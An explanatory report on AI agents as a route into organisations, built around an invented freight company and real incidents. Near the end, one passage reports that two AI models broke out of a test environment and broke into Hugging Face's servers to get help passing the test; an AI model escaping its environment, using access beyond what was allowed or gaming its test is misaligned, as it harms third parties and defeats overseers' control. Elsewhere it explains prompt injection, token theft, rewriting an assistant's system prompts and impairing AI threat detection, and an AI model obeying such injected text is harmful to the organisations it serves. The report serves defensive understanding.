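# Compromised AI systems as a way into organisations, and attacks on organisations that rely on AI for threat detection

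## What an AI system can reach inside an organisation

Many companies and public bodies now give AI systems work that used to need a member of staff with a login. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read data and take actions as well as write text. It may sort a department's email, correct source code or start servers in a rented data centre, and for each of these jobs it needs a password, a key or some other permission. An attacker who takes control of the agent can also use those permissions. Organisations also use AI models to search files and logs for signs of an attack, and an attacker who can fool or disable these models may go unnoticed. The two problems overlap because security tools that use AI also hold permissions, sometimes very wide ones.

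### How an intrusion unfolds

Intruders seldom reach their target directly. Their first step, initial access, gives them a foothold, which is a position inside the organisation's systems from which they can launch further attacks. They then move to other systems and accounts, which defenders call lateral movement, until they reach their objective. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides this process into fifteen tactics. Most of these support the attack, such as stealing passwords, exploring the network or hiding. The objective itself usually falls under exfiltration, which means stealing data, or impact, which means manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems.

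Marlow Freight is an invented company that books lorries for manufacturers. In the first version of this example, it has no AI. An attacker tricks an accounts clerk into giving up a password and gets into the clerk's mailbox. The attacker searches old messages and finds the login for a shared drive. A setup file on the drive contains a key to the company's cloud account (the rented computers that run its systems), and the attacker uses that key to copy the customer database. Getting from the mailbox to the database takes three steps, any of which could fail or show up in a log.

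Now suppose Marlow has an AI assistant that answers customers' email, fixes small faults in the booking website and adds computing capacity when traffic rises. For this it needs access to the support mailbox, the code repository (the store of the company's source code) and the cloud account. An attacker who compromises the assistant can skip most of the searching, because Marlow's own staff have already connected it to all three. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* entry for AI environments calls agents a valuable target because they "commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts". MITRE doesn't say how common this is, but it is easy to see how it happens when one agent does jobs that a company would otherwise divide among several people.

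### What the assistant holds

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a model plus external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Ordinary software connects these parts. It runs on a server with an operating system, a network address and perhaps an administration page, and that server can have the same faults as any other. The model may run elsewhere, on its vendor's machines.

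Credentials are stored on or near that server. A typical one is an API key, a long string of characters that a program presents where a person would type a password. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can call the service. The post adds that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

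A delegated token is a more limited credential that lets one service act on a user's account in another without the password. It usually follows the OAuth standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she gives the printing service her password, and anyone who breaks into that service gets the password and access to everything it protects. With OAuth, she logs in and approves the request on a server that the photo site trusts. That server then issues the printing service an access token with a scope (what the holder may do) and a lifetime. At Marlow, the support manager approves the assistant's request to read and send mail, the mail provider issues the token, and the assistant never sees the password. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the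 assistant can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so its access can continue long after the manager has forgotten about it.

Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. MITRE lists the use of stolen application access tokens as a lateral movement technique, because a thief can use one in place of a login. What the thief can do depends on the token's scope. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, part of the documentation for a common standard that links models to other systems, describes a client that requested every available scope at the start. Whoever steals its token can immediately use unrelated tools, and the company can't cancel the token without interrupting everything else that depends on it. The documentation recommends starting with a minimal scope and adding to it. Yet it also directs clients to request every listed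 scope when the server does not specify any, and leaves the user to narrow the request on the consent screen. Users may not do so, because people who face many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, according to NIST's post.

An assistant's actions may also be logged under the user's name. According to *AI Identity* (2026), organisations that apply OAuth to agents without changing it end up with either an agent that replays the user's own token or overly broad fixed keys. In the first case, the cloud provider's log shows the support manager deleting a server when the assistant did it, or an attacker did it through the assistant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. These tokens don't stop a theft, but they let investigators tell the manager's actions from the agent's.

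The assistant reaches the mailbox, repository and cloud account through connectors, which are software that links a model to other systems. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard to replace separate custom links for every data source. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that runs the assistant and holds the full conversation. The host contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and each server offers one kind of access, such as to files or a database. By design, a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

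That separation has a limit. A server may run on the user's own machine, and *Security Best Practices* warns that it then has the same privileges as the client. A hostile local connector may therefore be able to read files on the machine even if it never sees the conversation. Connectors are also numerous. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, cites measurements of more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in a single MCP catalogue.

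The assistant's memory also holds notes from earlier sessions and copies of company documents. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this collection of prompts, internal data and keys attractive to attackers in itself. The assistant reads text from outside the company too, including customers' emails, web pages and suppliers' documents. Anyone who knows Marlow's support address can send text to the model, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

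Companies have long given programs their own logins, known as service accounts, and have often managed them badly, with permanent keys that nobody reviews. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), agents are even riskier because they decide what to do while running, based on inputs their developers never saw, and can hand work on to other agents. Marlow's assistant has the same key as the old backup program, but an email can cause the assistant to misuse it, whereas someone would have had to rewrite the backup program.

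### The access graph and the blast radius

An access graph is a map whose points are systems and accounts and whose arrows show which of them gives access to which. Marlow's looks like this:

| From | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Support mailbox | Delegated token to read and send mail |
| AI assistant | Code repository | Delegated token to read and change code |
| AI assistant | Cloud account | Stored key with administrator rights |
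| Support mailbox | Hauliers' booking portal | Password-reset links arrive by email |
| Code repository | Booking website | Approved changes go live automatically, and the assistant can approve its own |
| Booking website | Customer database | The website looks up orders |
| Cloud account | Booking website, customer database, backups | All three run there |
| Accounts clerk's laptop | Payroll service | Saved login |

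The blast radius of a point is everything an attacker can reach from it by following arrows. For a starting point *a*, it is the set B(*a*) = {*v* : a path of arrows leads from *a* to *v*}. *SoK* reports nearly the same definition from earlier work, the set of all resources a subject can access within a permission graph. Marlow's assistant holds three credentials, but its blast radius has seven points: the mailbox, the portal, the repository, the website, the cloud account, the database and the backups. Payroll is outside the blast radius because no path leads there.

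If Marlow replaces the administrator key with one that can only read performance figures, an attacker who controls the assistant can no longer reach the cloud account or the backups. The attacker can still get customer data by changing the website's code so that the website fetches it from the database. Someone who checked the assistant's permissions one at a time would probably miss this, because none of them lists the database.

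The set is too large in one respect, because it treats every arrow as open. A real system may check each request, ask a person to approve it, or allow reading but refuse sending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) stresses that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so the right to open a document need not include the right to send it. The blast radius is therefore better read as an upper limit on the damage than as a forecast of it.

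The map can also leave out some of what an attacker can reach, because some dependencies appear in no list of permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose output other agents gradually come to rely on. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took each action. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. At Marlow, for example, a customer without access to the cloud account can send email to a program that has it.

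### Four routes to the same assistant

What an attacker gains depends on how they got in. A flaw in the surrounding software, such as an administration page that Marlow left open to the internet, can give them control of the server and the credentials on it. Stolen credentials give them access to the mailbox, repository or cloud account from their own computer, without using the assistant again. A tampered component, such as a connector or model file that Marlow's developers install in good faith, can run the attacker's code with the assistant's permissions. Prompt injection gives them control over the model's instructions, which lets them direct any action the assistant can already take.

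These need different repairs. A software update closes a hole in the server, but a token that the thief has already copied keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. Revoking tokens is of little use while a tampered connector is still in place to collect the new ones. Neither updating the software nor revoking tokens protects against a malicious email that arrives later.

One route often leads into another, and the stages of an ordinary intrusion reappear inside the AI system. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces this for attacks that begin with a prompt. The attacker gains a foothold by getting hostile text into the context window, which is the text a model is processing at a given moment. The model may refuse to obey that text, so the next stage is to overcome the refusal. Attackers traditionally do reconnaissance before breaking in, but here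 they do it afterwards, by using the injected prompt to make the assistant report what it can reach. Persistence, remote control, lateral movement and the final objective follow. The paper excludes conventional exploits such as memory corruption, even where the outcome is similar, because no prompt triggers them.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed thirty-six prominent studies and incidents and found that many passed through four or more of the seven stages. Their paper gives the number as at least twenty-one in one place and at least fifteen in another. Either figure is enough to show that long attack chains work against real products, but the review can't establish how common they are because it covered prominent cases and included researchers' demonstrations.

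### Who is watching

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A company of Marlow's size would probably hire an outside SOC. The SOC works from telemetry, which consists of the logs, alerts and error reports that systems record about their own activity, such as a login at three in the morning or a program that suddenly opens thousands of files. Systems produce far more telemetry than people can read, so the SOC uses software, some of it AI, to pick out what needs attention.

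A learned detector is a model trained on examples to tell malicious files or behaviour from harmless ones. It typically computes a score from measurements of a file or a stretch of activity, and raises an alert if the score is above some threshold. An LLM analyst is a large language model that reads the telemetry or the suspicious file and produces a verdict, a summary or advice. The detector might give the night-time login a score of 0.93, while the analyst might write that the login came from a new country, that the same account then downloaded the customer list, and that the SOC should lock it. The two fail differently because an attacker can often write some of the text that an LLM analyst reads.

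Either would have difficulty with a hijacked assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that detection models are typically tuned to normal behaviour, so an intruder using a trusted agent's identity may not stand out until something plainly abnormal happens. Marlow's assistant is meant to read mail and change code all day, so an intruder using it to do the same might not look unusual.

Attackers also target security tools directly. MITRE lists this as a separate tactic, "Defense Impairment", which covers breaking those tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening. If the SOC lets its LLM analyst lock accounts or disconnect laptops, the analyst is also an AI agent and belongs on the access graph, with an arrow to every account and laptop it can shut off.

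### Whose AI is it?

Criminals and spies also use their own AI to write convincing emails, look for software flaws or sort through stolen files. This changes how fast and how cheaply they work, but it doesn't by itself make the organisation's AI part of the attack. The organisation's AI is part of the attack only if the attack depended on a system that the organisation had chosen to run or rely on. If an attacker's model writes the message that fools Marlow's accounts clerk, the attack would have worked just as well without Marlow's assistant. An AI system is a victim when the attacker breaks into it, steals from it or deceives it, and a vehicle when the attacker uses its permissions to get somewhere else.

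One incident can involve both an attacker's own model and a compromised assistant. An attacker might use a model to draft a hundred versions of a customer complaint, each with hidden instructions, and send them to Marlow's support address until the assistant follows one. The model speeds up the drafting, but the attacker reaches the mailbox through the assistant's token.

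## Break-ins through AI servers, notebooks and connectors

An attacker can often gain an AI system's permissions through an ordinary flaw in the software around the model, such as a page that doesn't require a password, without having to manipulate the model itself.

AI servers can be more valuable to the intruder than other machines, though. Suppose an analyst at Marlow Freight, the invented company from the earlier example, forecasts demand for lorries in a notebook. A notebook is a web page where a user types short pieces of code, runs them and sees the results underneath, and people who build AI models use notebooks constantly. Because a notebook runs whatever code its user types, an attacker who gets in can run programs without looking for a second flaw. The analyst has made the notebook reachable from the internet to work from home. The notebook also has to fetch booking records from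 Marlow's cloud account, so the analyst has saved a key to that account on the same machine. If the notebook's login check is faulty, an attacker anywhere on the internet could get in and use the key to reach the customer database.

### From a notebook to a database

An intruder followed almost this path on 10 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, reconstructed the attack for the cloud security company Sysdig. The intruder got in through marimo, a notebook program with a built-in terminal for typing commands to the computer itself. In versions before 0.23.0, anyone could open that terminal over the internet without logging in. The Hacker News (2026) describes the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-39987, as critical.

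The rest of the chain used SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer, often with a private key file instead of a password. It also used a bastion, an intermediate server through which staff reach internal machines.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did | What the step depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23 | Opened a terminal on the notebook server | The server was reachable from the internet and ran an unpatched version |
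| 18:24 | Began collecting credentials, and got two for the cloud account | Working keys were on the server |
| 19:26 | Fetched an SSH private key from the cloud account's secret store | The cloud keys worked from outside addresses and allowed the holder to list and read secrets |
| 19:30 | Logged in to the bastion | The bastion accepted the SSH key from unfamiliar addresses |
| 19:31 to 19:32 | Found a database password and copied out the database | The password was in a file on the bastion, which had a network path to the database |

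Only the first row involves a bug in marimo. After that, the intruder used valid credentials with the permissions their owner had given them. The SSH key was stored in AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for keeping passwords and keys out of ordinary files, but a credential that gave access to it was stored on the notebook server.

Clark says that the whole chain took under an hour, although the times in the same report add up to about 69 minutes. The logs show no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a cloud key. The intruder then got from the vault to a copy of the database in less than six minutes. A defender who had spotted the theft of the cloud keys would have had about an hour to cancel them, whereas one who first noticed the login to the bastion would have had under two minutes. The intruder also sent twelve requests to the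 vault from eleven different network addresses, so that no single address stood out.

Clark believes that an AI agent carried out the later stages, because he sees signs that the commands were composed during the attack. One is a stray remark in Chinese among the commands, meaning "see what else we can do". The intruder also put markers between the results and cut long ones short, which helps a program that has to read them and decide on the next step. The database password came from a file that the intruder had opened moments before. Clark doesn't treat speed as evidence, because a well-written script is fast too.

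Clark's argument about the copied tables is weaker. The intruder copied specific tables, including one called "credential", from a database, although nothing on the bastion revealed what the database was for. Clark thinks a model guessed the table names from its general knowledge of such databases. But the intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying "credential", and may have read the name there. That would still suggest an intruder who reacted to what it found, which fits an agent better than a fixed script. Clark concedes that a good script could show any one of the signs of machine reading, and his case depends on finding so many of them within 113 seconds. An agent seems the most likely explanation.

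The agent was the attacker's own, and the account doesn't describe any of the victim's models playing a part. Clark thinks AI made the attack less work, since the attacker didn't have to write a script for each new target. He doesn't name a victim, and the network could have belonged to a real company or been a decoy that researchers set up for intruders to attack.

The same flaw can expose different things on different machines. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a second marimo intrusion, on 29 May, in which the intruder could reach Docker's control channel. Docker runs programs in containers, which are meant to isolate each program from the rest of the machine. The intruder used the channel to escape the container and reach credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines.

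The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists the marimo flaw in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It gives federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one, and the deadline for marimo's had passed by the time Clark's first report came out on 26 May.

### A connector that held its customers' tokens

While a notebook server usually exposes its owner's credentials, a connector shared by many customers can expose all of theirs. This happened at Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies. Its connector, an MCP server, let customers use their own AI assistants to manage their sites in mStudio, Mittwald's control panel. To act on each customer's behalf, the connector handled their session tokens, the proof of identity that a service issues after login so that the user needn't log in again for every click.

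*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) relays the company's own timeline. The attacker first tested a flaw in the connector on 21 October. From 23 October they opened test accounts and used the platform's features much like an ordinary customer, which Mittwald regards as deliberate camouflage. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. They had undetected access for eight days, until Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on 4 November and switched the connector off. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects.

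The company says the attacker read no passwords, but each stolen token was enough to open mStudio with its owner's full rights, including access to every project the owner could reach. The damage could also spread beyond the people who had connected an assistant, because an agency's projects are often its clients' websites. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that Mittwald gave agencies template letters for informing their clients.

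It is less clear what the attacker did with the tokens. *Mittwald gehackt*, published by Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss competitor, says that some projects showed traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald is telling the affected customers individually and has found no sign that anyone has published their data.

Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, said the attacker appeared to have used AI, since only seconds separated some steps in the logs that would have taken a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, found that the company offered no other evidence and didn't immediately respond when asked to distinguish AI tools from conventional scripts. Clark set aside this kind of timing evidence in the marimo case, and it can't establish whether the attacker used AI here either.

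Meyer promised a detailed account for the week beginning 9 November. On 13 November KIberblick was still waiting for it, and Mittwald hadn't said what the flaw was or whether it was in the company's own code or in an MCP library. A flaw in a library could affect many more organisations, since other connectors built on it could have the same flaw.

By then Mittwald had suffered another attack. On the night before 12 November the attackers exploited a flaw in its public website, and the company again shut off mStudio and SSH access as a precaution. It said it had found no evidence of access to internal systems. Both services were back the next day, but the connector stayed offline, and Mittwald pointed users to a command-line tool instead.

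### How exposed are other connectors?

Other connectors have similar weaknesses. In *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors*, the security company Trend Micro counted 492 MCP servers that had no client authentication or data encryption. In a later report, *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*, it said that the number of exposed servers had nearly tripled within a few months, and warned that some could give an attacker control of a company's cloud services. An exposed server isn't necessarily compromised, and some of these may have held nothing worth stealing.

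Companies that don't want to run their own connectors can rent them, which again puts many customers' credentials in one place. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration mistake at a popular hosting service for MCP servers. The mistake exposed an administrative credential with far too many permissions, which gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and potentially to their customers' API keys. Researchers reported the problem, and the service quickly fixed it.

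CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-54052*, an entry in a public Croatian catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in n8n-MCP, which connects AI assistants to the automation tool n8n. Where several customers shared one installation, any of them could read backups of the others' workflows, including references to credentials, and could delete those backups. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10.

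CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-41495* describes another fault in the same connector, which wrote access tokens and API keys to its logs even when it rejected a request. Many companies forward their logs to a SOC or an outside supplier, so people with no right to use the keys could have seen them. The developers have fixed both faults. Such entries record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so they are better evidence of how often programmers make these mistakes than of how often attackers exploit them.

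### Lilli and its standing instructions

The intruders at Mittwald and in the marimo case wanted to reach what lay beyond the AI software. At McKinsey, an ordinary flaw may also have let outsiders control what an AI system told its users. The consulting firm had built the system, an internal assistant called Lilli, to search its documents and answer employees' questions. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak* cites the firm's own figures, which show that 72 percent of staff were active on the platform and sent it more than 500,000 prompts a month.

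On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, without giving the agent a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database.

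Programs usually send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program inserts a user's text directly into a command, the user can add commands of their own, which is known as SQL injection. Lilli's developers had guarded against this in the text of each search, but not in the names of the data fields that came with it. The database's error messages showed the agent what was wrong with its attempts, and after fifteen rounds the agent was receiving live data. It also found that Lilli sometimes failed to check whether a user was allowed to see a record, and it used this flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

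CodeWall says its agent had full read and write access within two hours, and lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. The firm's investigation, with outside forensic help, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

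CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts can both be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that CodeWall mixes up data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took away. CodeWall's large numbers seem to refer to data the agent could have reached. CodeWall describes reading only employee identifiers and search histories. McKinsey's denial covers only client data, although a consultant's searches might well name a client.

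CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so outsiders can't check the numbers, and it had a product to sell. But its chief executive, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey could have objected to anything plainly false. A person quoted in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* confirmed that McKinsey had patched the holes and taken its development environment offline within hours.

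Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, according to CodeWall. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, sent to the model with each user's question, on how to answer and what to refuse. CodeWall says an attacker could have replaced these instructions with a single request, because the injection allowed writing as well as reading. It doesn't say that it changed any, and describes its testing as limited to verification. The claim that the prompts could be rewritten is plausible but rests on CodeWall's word, and according to the commentary, the post has too little technical detail to support full write access in two hours.

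If an attacker had rewritten them, Lilli would have followed the new instructions as it had the old ones, without needing to be tricked. D'Angelo notes that the attacker would not have had to deploy new code. CodeWall suggests that the attacker could have skewed financial models or strategic advice, which consultants would have trusted because it came from their own firm's tool. The new instructions could also have made Lilli include confidential information in answers that consultants then pasted into client documents, or removed its restrictions on disclosing internal data.

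CodeWall adds that such a change "leaves no log trail". According to the commentary, this claim is too absolute, because a company that logs database changes or keeps old versions of its prompts might well notice. But reinstalling Lilli's software would probably not have helped while the altered instructions stayed in the database.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had decided to attack the company, whereas CodeWall had chosen to test McKinsey's systems, although its agent suggested the target. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of their environment during a security test by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information that would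 help them pass the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company began working with OpenAI to fix the flaws.

Companies often decide how much protection a server needs by asking who might want to attack it. The models went to Hugging Face because its servers had something useful for their task, even though nobody at OpenAI had any quarrel with the company.

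## Stolen tokens and keys held by AI services

The intruder at Mittwald needed a flaw in the company's connector only to get the tokens. Each token then gave access to its owner's account. Many AI services similarly keep customers' tokens on their own servers, so a break-in at one service can expose companies whose own systems have no flaw.

Suppose Marlow Freight pays an outside AI service to answer customer email, and Marlow's support manager has approved the service's access to the mailbox. A thief who copies the delegated token from the service's servers can send the same requests as the service, and the mail provider will accept them as long as the token is valid and its scope covers them. The provider won't ask for a password or a code from the manager's phone, because those are part of the original login, and it won't show a new consent screen, because the manager has already consented.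 The attack doesn't require a bug in the provider's software.

Changing the manager's password may not stop the thief. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens survive password changes and that companies rarely review them after first approving them. In the mail provider's logs, the thief's activity would look like the approved service reading mail, perhaps from an unfamiliar IP address. Unless someone at Marlow notices the address, the company may not learn of the theft until the service reports it.

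### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens in this way against hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to deal with potential buyers. According to The Record, Drift keeps track of a company's dealings with customers and connects to Salesforce, where many companies store their sales and support records. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had bought Drift the year before.

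*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports what Google found. From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the intruder used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruder counted and copied records of various types, such as users and support cases, then searched the copies for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google believes the intruder mainly wanted these credentials. Any that worked would open another route into the victim's systems. Support cases are a sensible place to look for them because people sometimes include credentials when they ask for help.

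CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Austin Larsen of Google as counting "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both may be right, since Google's figure can include organisations that lost nothing, and 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Larsen's colleague Tyler McLellan attributed the scale to a single token stolen from Salesloft, which let the intruder access the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. At the time, Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, hadn't seen anyone use the harvested credentials, so the evidence for the data theft is much stronger than the evidence for any further break-ins.

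The attacks stopped on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Salesloft first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder also had tokens for Drift's email connection. The intruder had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's mail, calendar and document service for companies. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

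Mandiant later traced the theft back to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store source code. According to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access to the account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. When CyberScoop covered these findings, Salesloft still hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or reached AWS, or why Drift kept the tokens there. The intruder was therefore active inside Salesloft for months before the known exports began, and Drift's customers had no way to see that activity.

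### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Drift's customers had chosen to use Drift, but Vercel lost data in spring 2026 through an AI tool it had never bought. Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. *Security Update* (Context.ai, 2026) describes the tool, the Context AI Office Suite, as a workspace where AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear to have let an individual employee do this.

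No single party has published evidence for the whole attack chain. Vercel (2026) describes its own part in a security bulletin, Context.ai describes the token theft, and Trend Micro adds an account of how the attack began, based on outside research.

| What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| Malware that steals passwords infected a Context.ai employee's computer, in about February 2026 | Trend Micro, relying on the security company Hudson Rock and on press coverage |
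| An intruder entered Context.ai's AWS environment in March | Context.ai |
| The intruder took users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai, which calls this likely |
| The intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account | Vercel; Context.ai adds that they appear to have used a stolen token |
| The intruder got into the employee's Vercel account, and from there into internal systems | Vercel |
| The intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables | Vercel |

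Environment variables are settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when it starts, and developers often keep keys and passwords in them. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back later. The intruder got variables without that mark. According to Trend Micro, developers had to mark each variable themselves, so a database password entered without the mark would have stayed readable. Trend Micro also describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted, but Vercel says the intruder decrypted them, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says the company encrypts all of them. Encryption did little to protect the variables, because the intruder had reached systems that could decrypt them.

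Vercel hasn't disclosed how the intruder got from an employee's Google account into its internal systems. Trend Micro suggests that the intruder might have used the account to log in to other services, found credentials in the employee's mail or documents, or gone through another connected tool. Rauch also suspected that AI had sped up the intruder, but like Mittwald's managing director, he based this largely on how fast the attack moved. He also cited the intruder's knowledge of Vercel.

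Context.ai noticed the intrusion into its AWS environment in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike, told one customer and shut the environment down. It realised only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens as well. Shutting down the environment would not have disabled any tokens already copied. One Vercel customer says that OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the incident, about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a sign that a key was already circulating, but cautions that a single person's report doesn't prove Vercel knew.

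Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply chain attack, because the intruder went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach Vercel's customers, who may never have heard of Context.ai. Vercel says the intruder compromised a limited subset of customers. Vercel later found a small number of others, but it gives no figure. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

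### Theft of model access

The keys at Vercel were useful mainly for the access they gave to other systems. A key to an AI model is worth money even if it gives access to nothing else. Vendors usually charge by how much text a model reads and writes, and they bill the key's owner. A thief can therefore run the model at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials and victims left with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that some of the victims Google studied ran up more than $100,000 in a day. They included banks and other financial firms, retailers and transport companies. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("half a million requests in 8 hours", 2026)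 reports that one victim was billed nearly $1 million, while the thieves sold unlimited access for $60.

Some buyers of stolen keys want cheap AI. Others may want to train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation that takes a great many requests. Criminals also use the keys for further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings by the security company Bitsight about an autonomous hacking tool that is sold on criminal forums and runs on stolen keys. The owner of such a key would be paying for attacks on other companies.

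In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), working for the security company Wiz, traced the use of two stolen keys. Two organisations had been using the keys through a vendor that an intruder then breached. Within thirty minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request to a model. For the next few days, a small program sent between 14 and 120 requests a day to check that the keys still worked. Few companies would notice so little extra traffic on a key they use heavily. On the fourth day, someone tried one of the keys on models from many vendors, and a few hours later began sending requests in bulk. They sent about 800,000 in thirty hours, roughly seven a second, and about 90 percent succeeded. The theft ended when the key was repaired or replaced.

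In October 2026, the month Read and McCarthy's title refers to, at least nine platforms that developers use to build or run AI software disclosed intrusions. According to public reports, the attackers searched for stored environment variables, above all those that give access to AI models. One platform, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) count twenty more related disclosures by 23 November. They warn against treating the use of ARTEX, a popular attack tool, as a sign of a single campaign, because unrelated attackers use it.

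Railway, another of the nine, has published one of the fuller accounts. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain that the attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' programs and found a credential there. Railway had meant the credential only for build work, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as if from a trusted program. The attacker could then read some customers' build records, which included keys, and a copy of Railway's source code, which helped them find other ways in. Railway's engineers received an alert six and a half hours after the first exploit. The attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway believes the attacker wanted AI keys to sell for distillation. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the unauthorised AI use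 at about $740,000.

### Three disclosures with different causes

At the start of November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped three more companies under the theft of AI access and the use of AI attack tools. Only Northflank's case clearly involves stolen model access.

Northflank hosts applications and databases. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that on 30 October Northflank used its status page to tell customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted". Later that day Northflank added that users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) noted on 31 October that the company hadn't disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected.

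Trigger.dev runs background jobs for other companies' software. In *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), the company's technical chief confirms that an attacker got the environment variables of some customer organisations. He doesn't mention AI keys or any misuse of them. Some of the variables may well have held such keys, but that is a guess.

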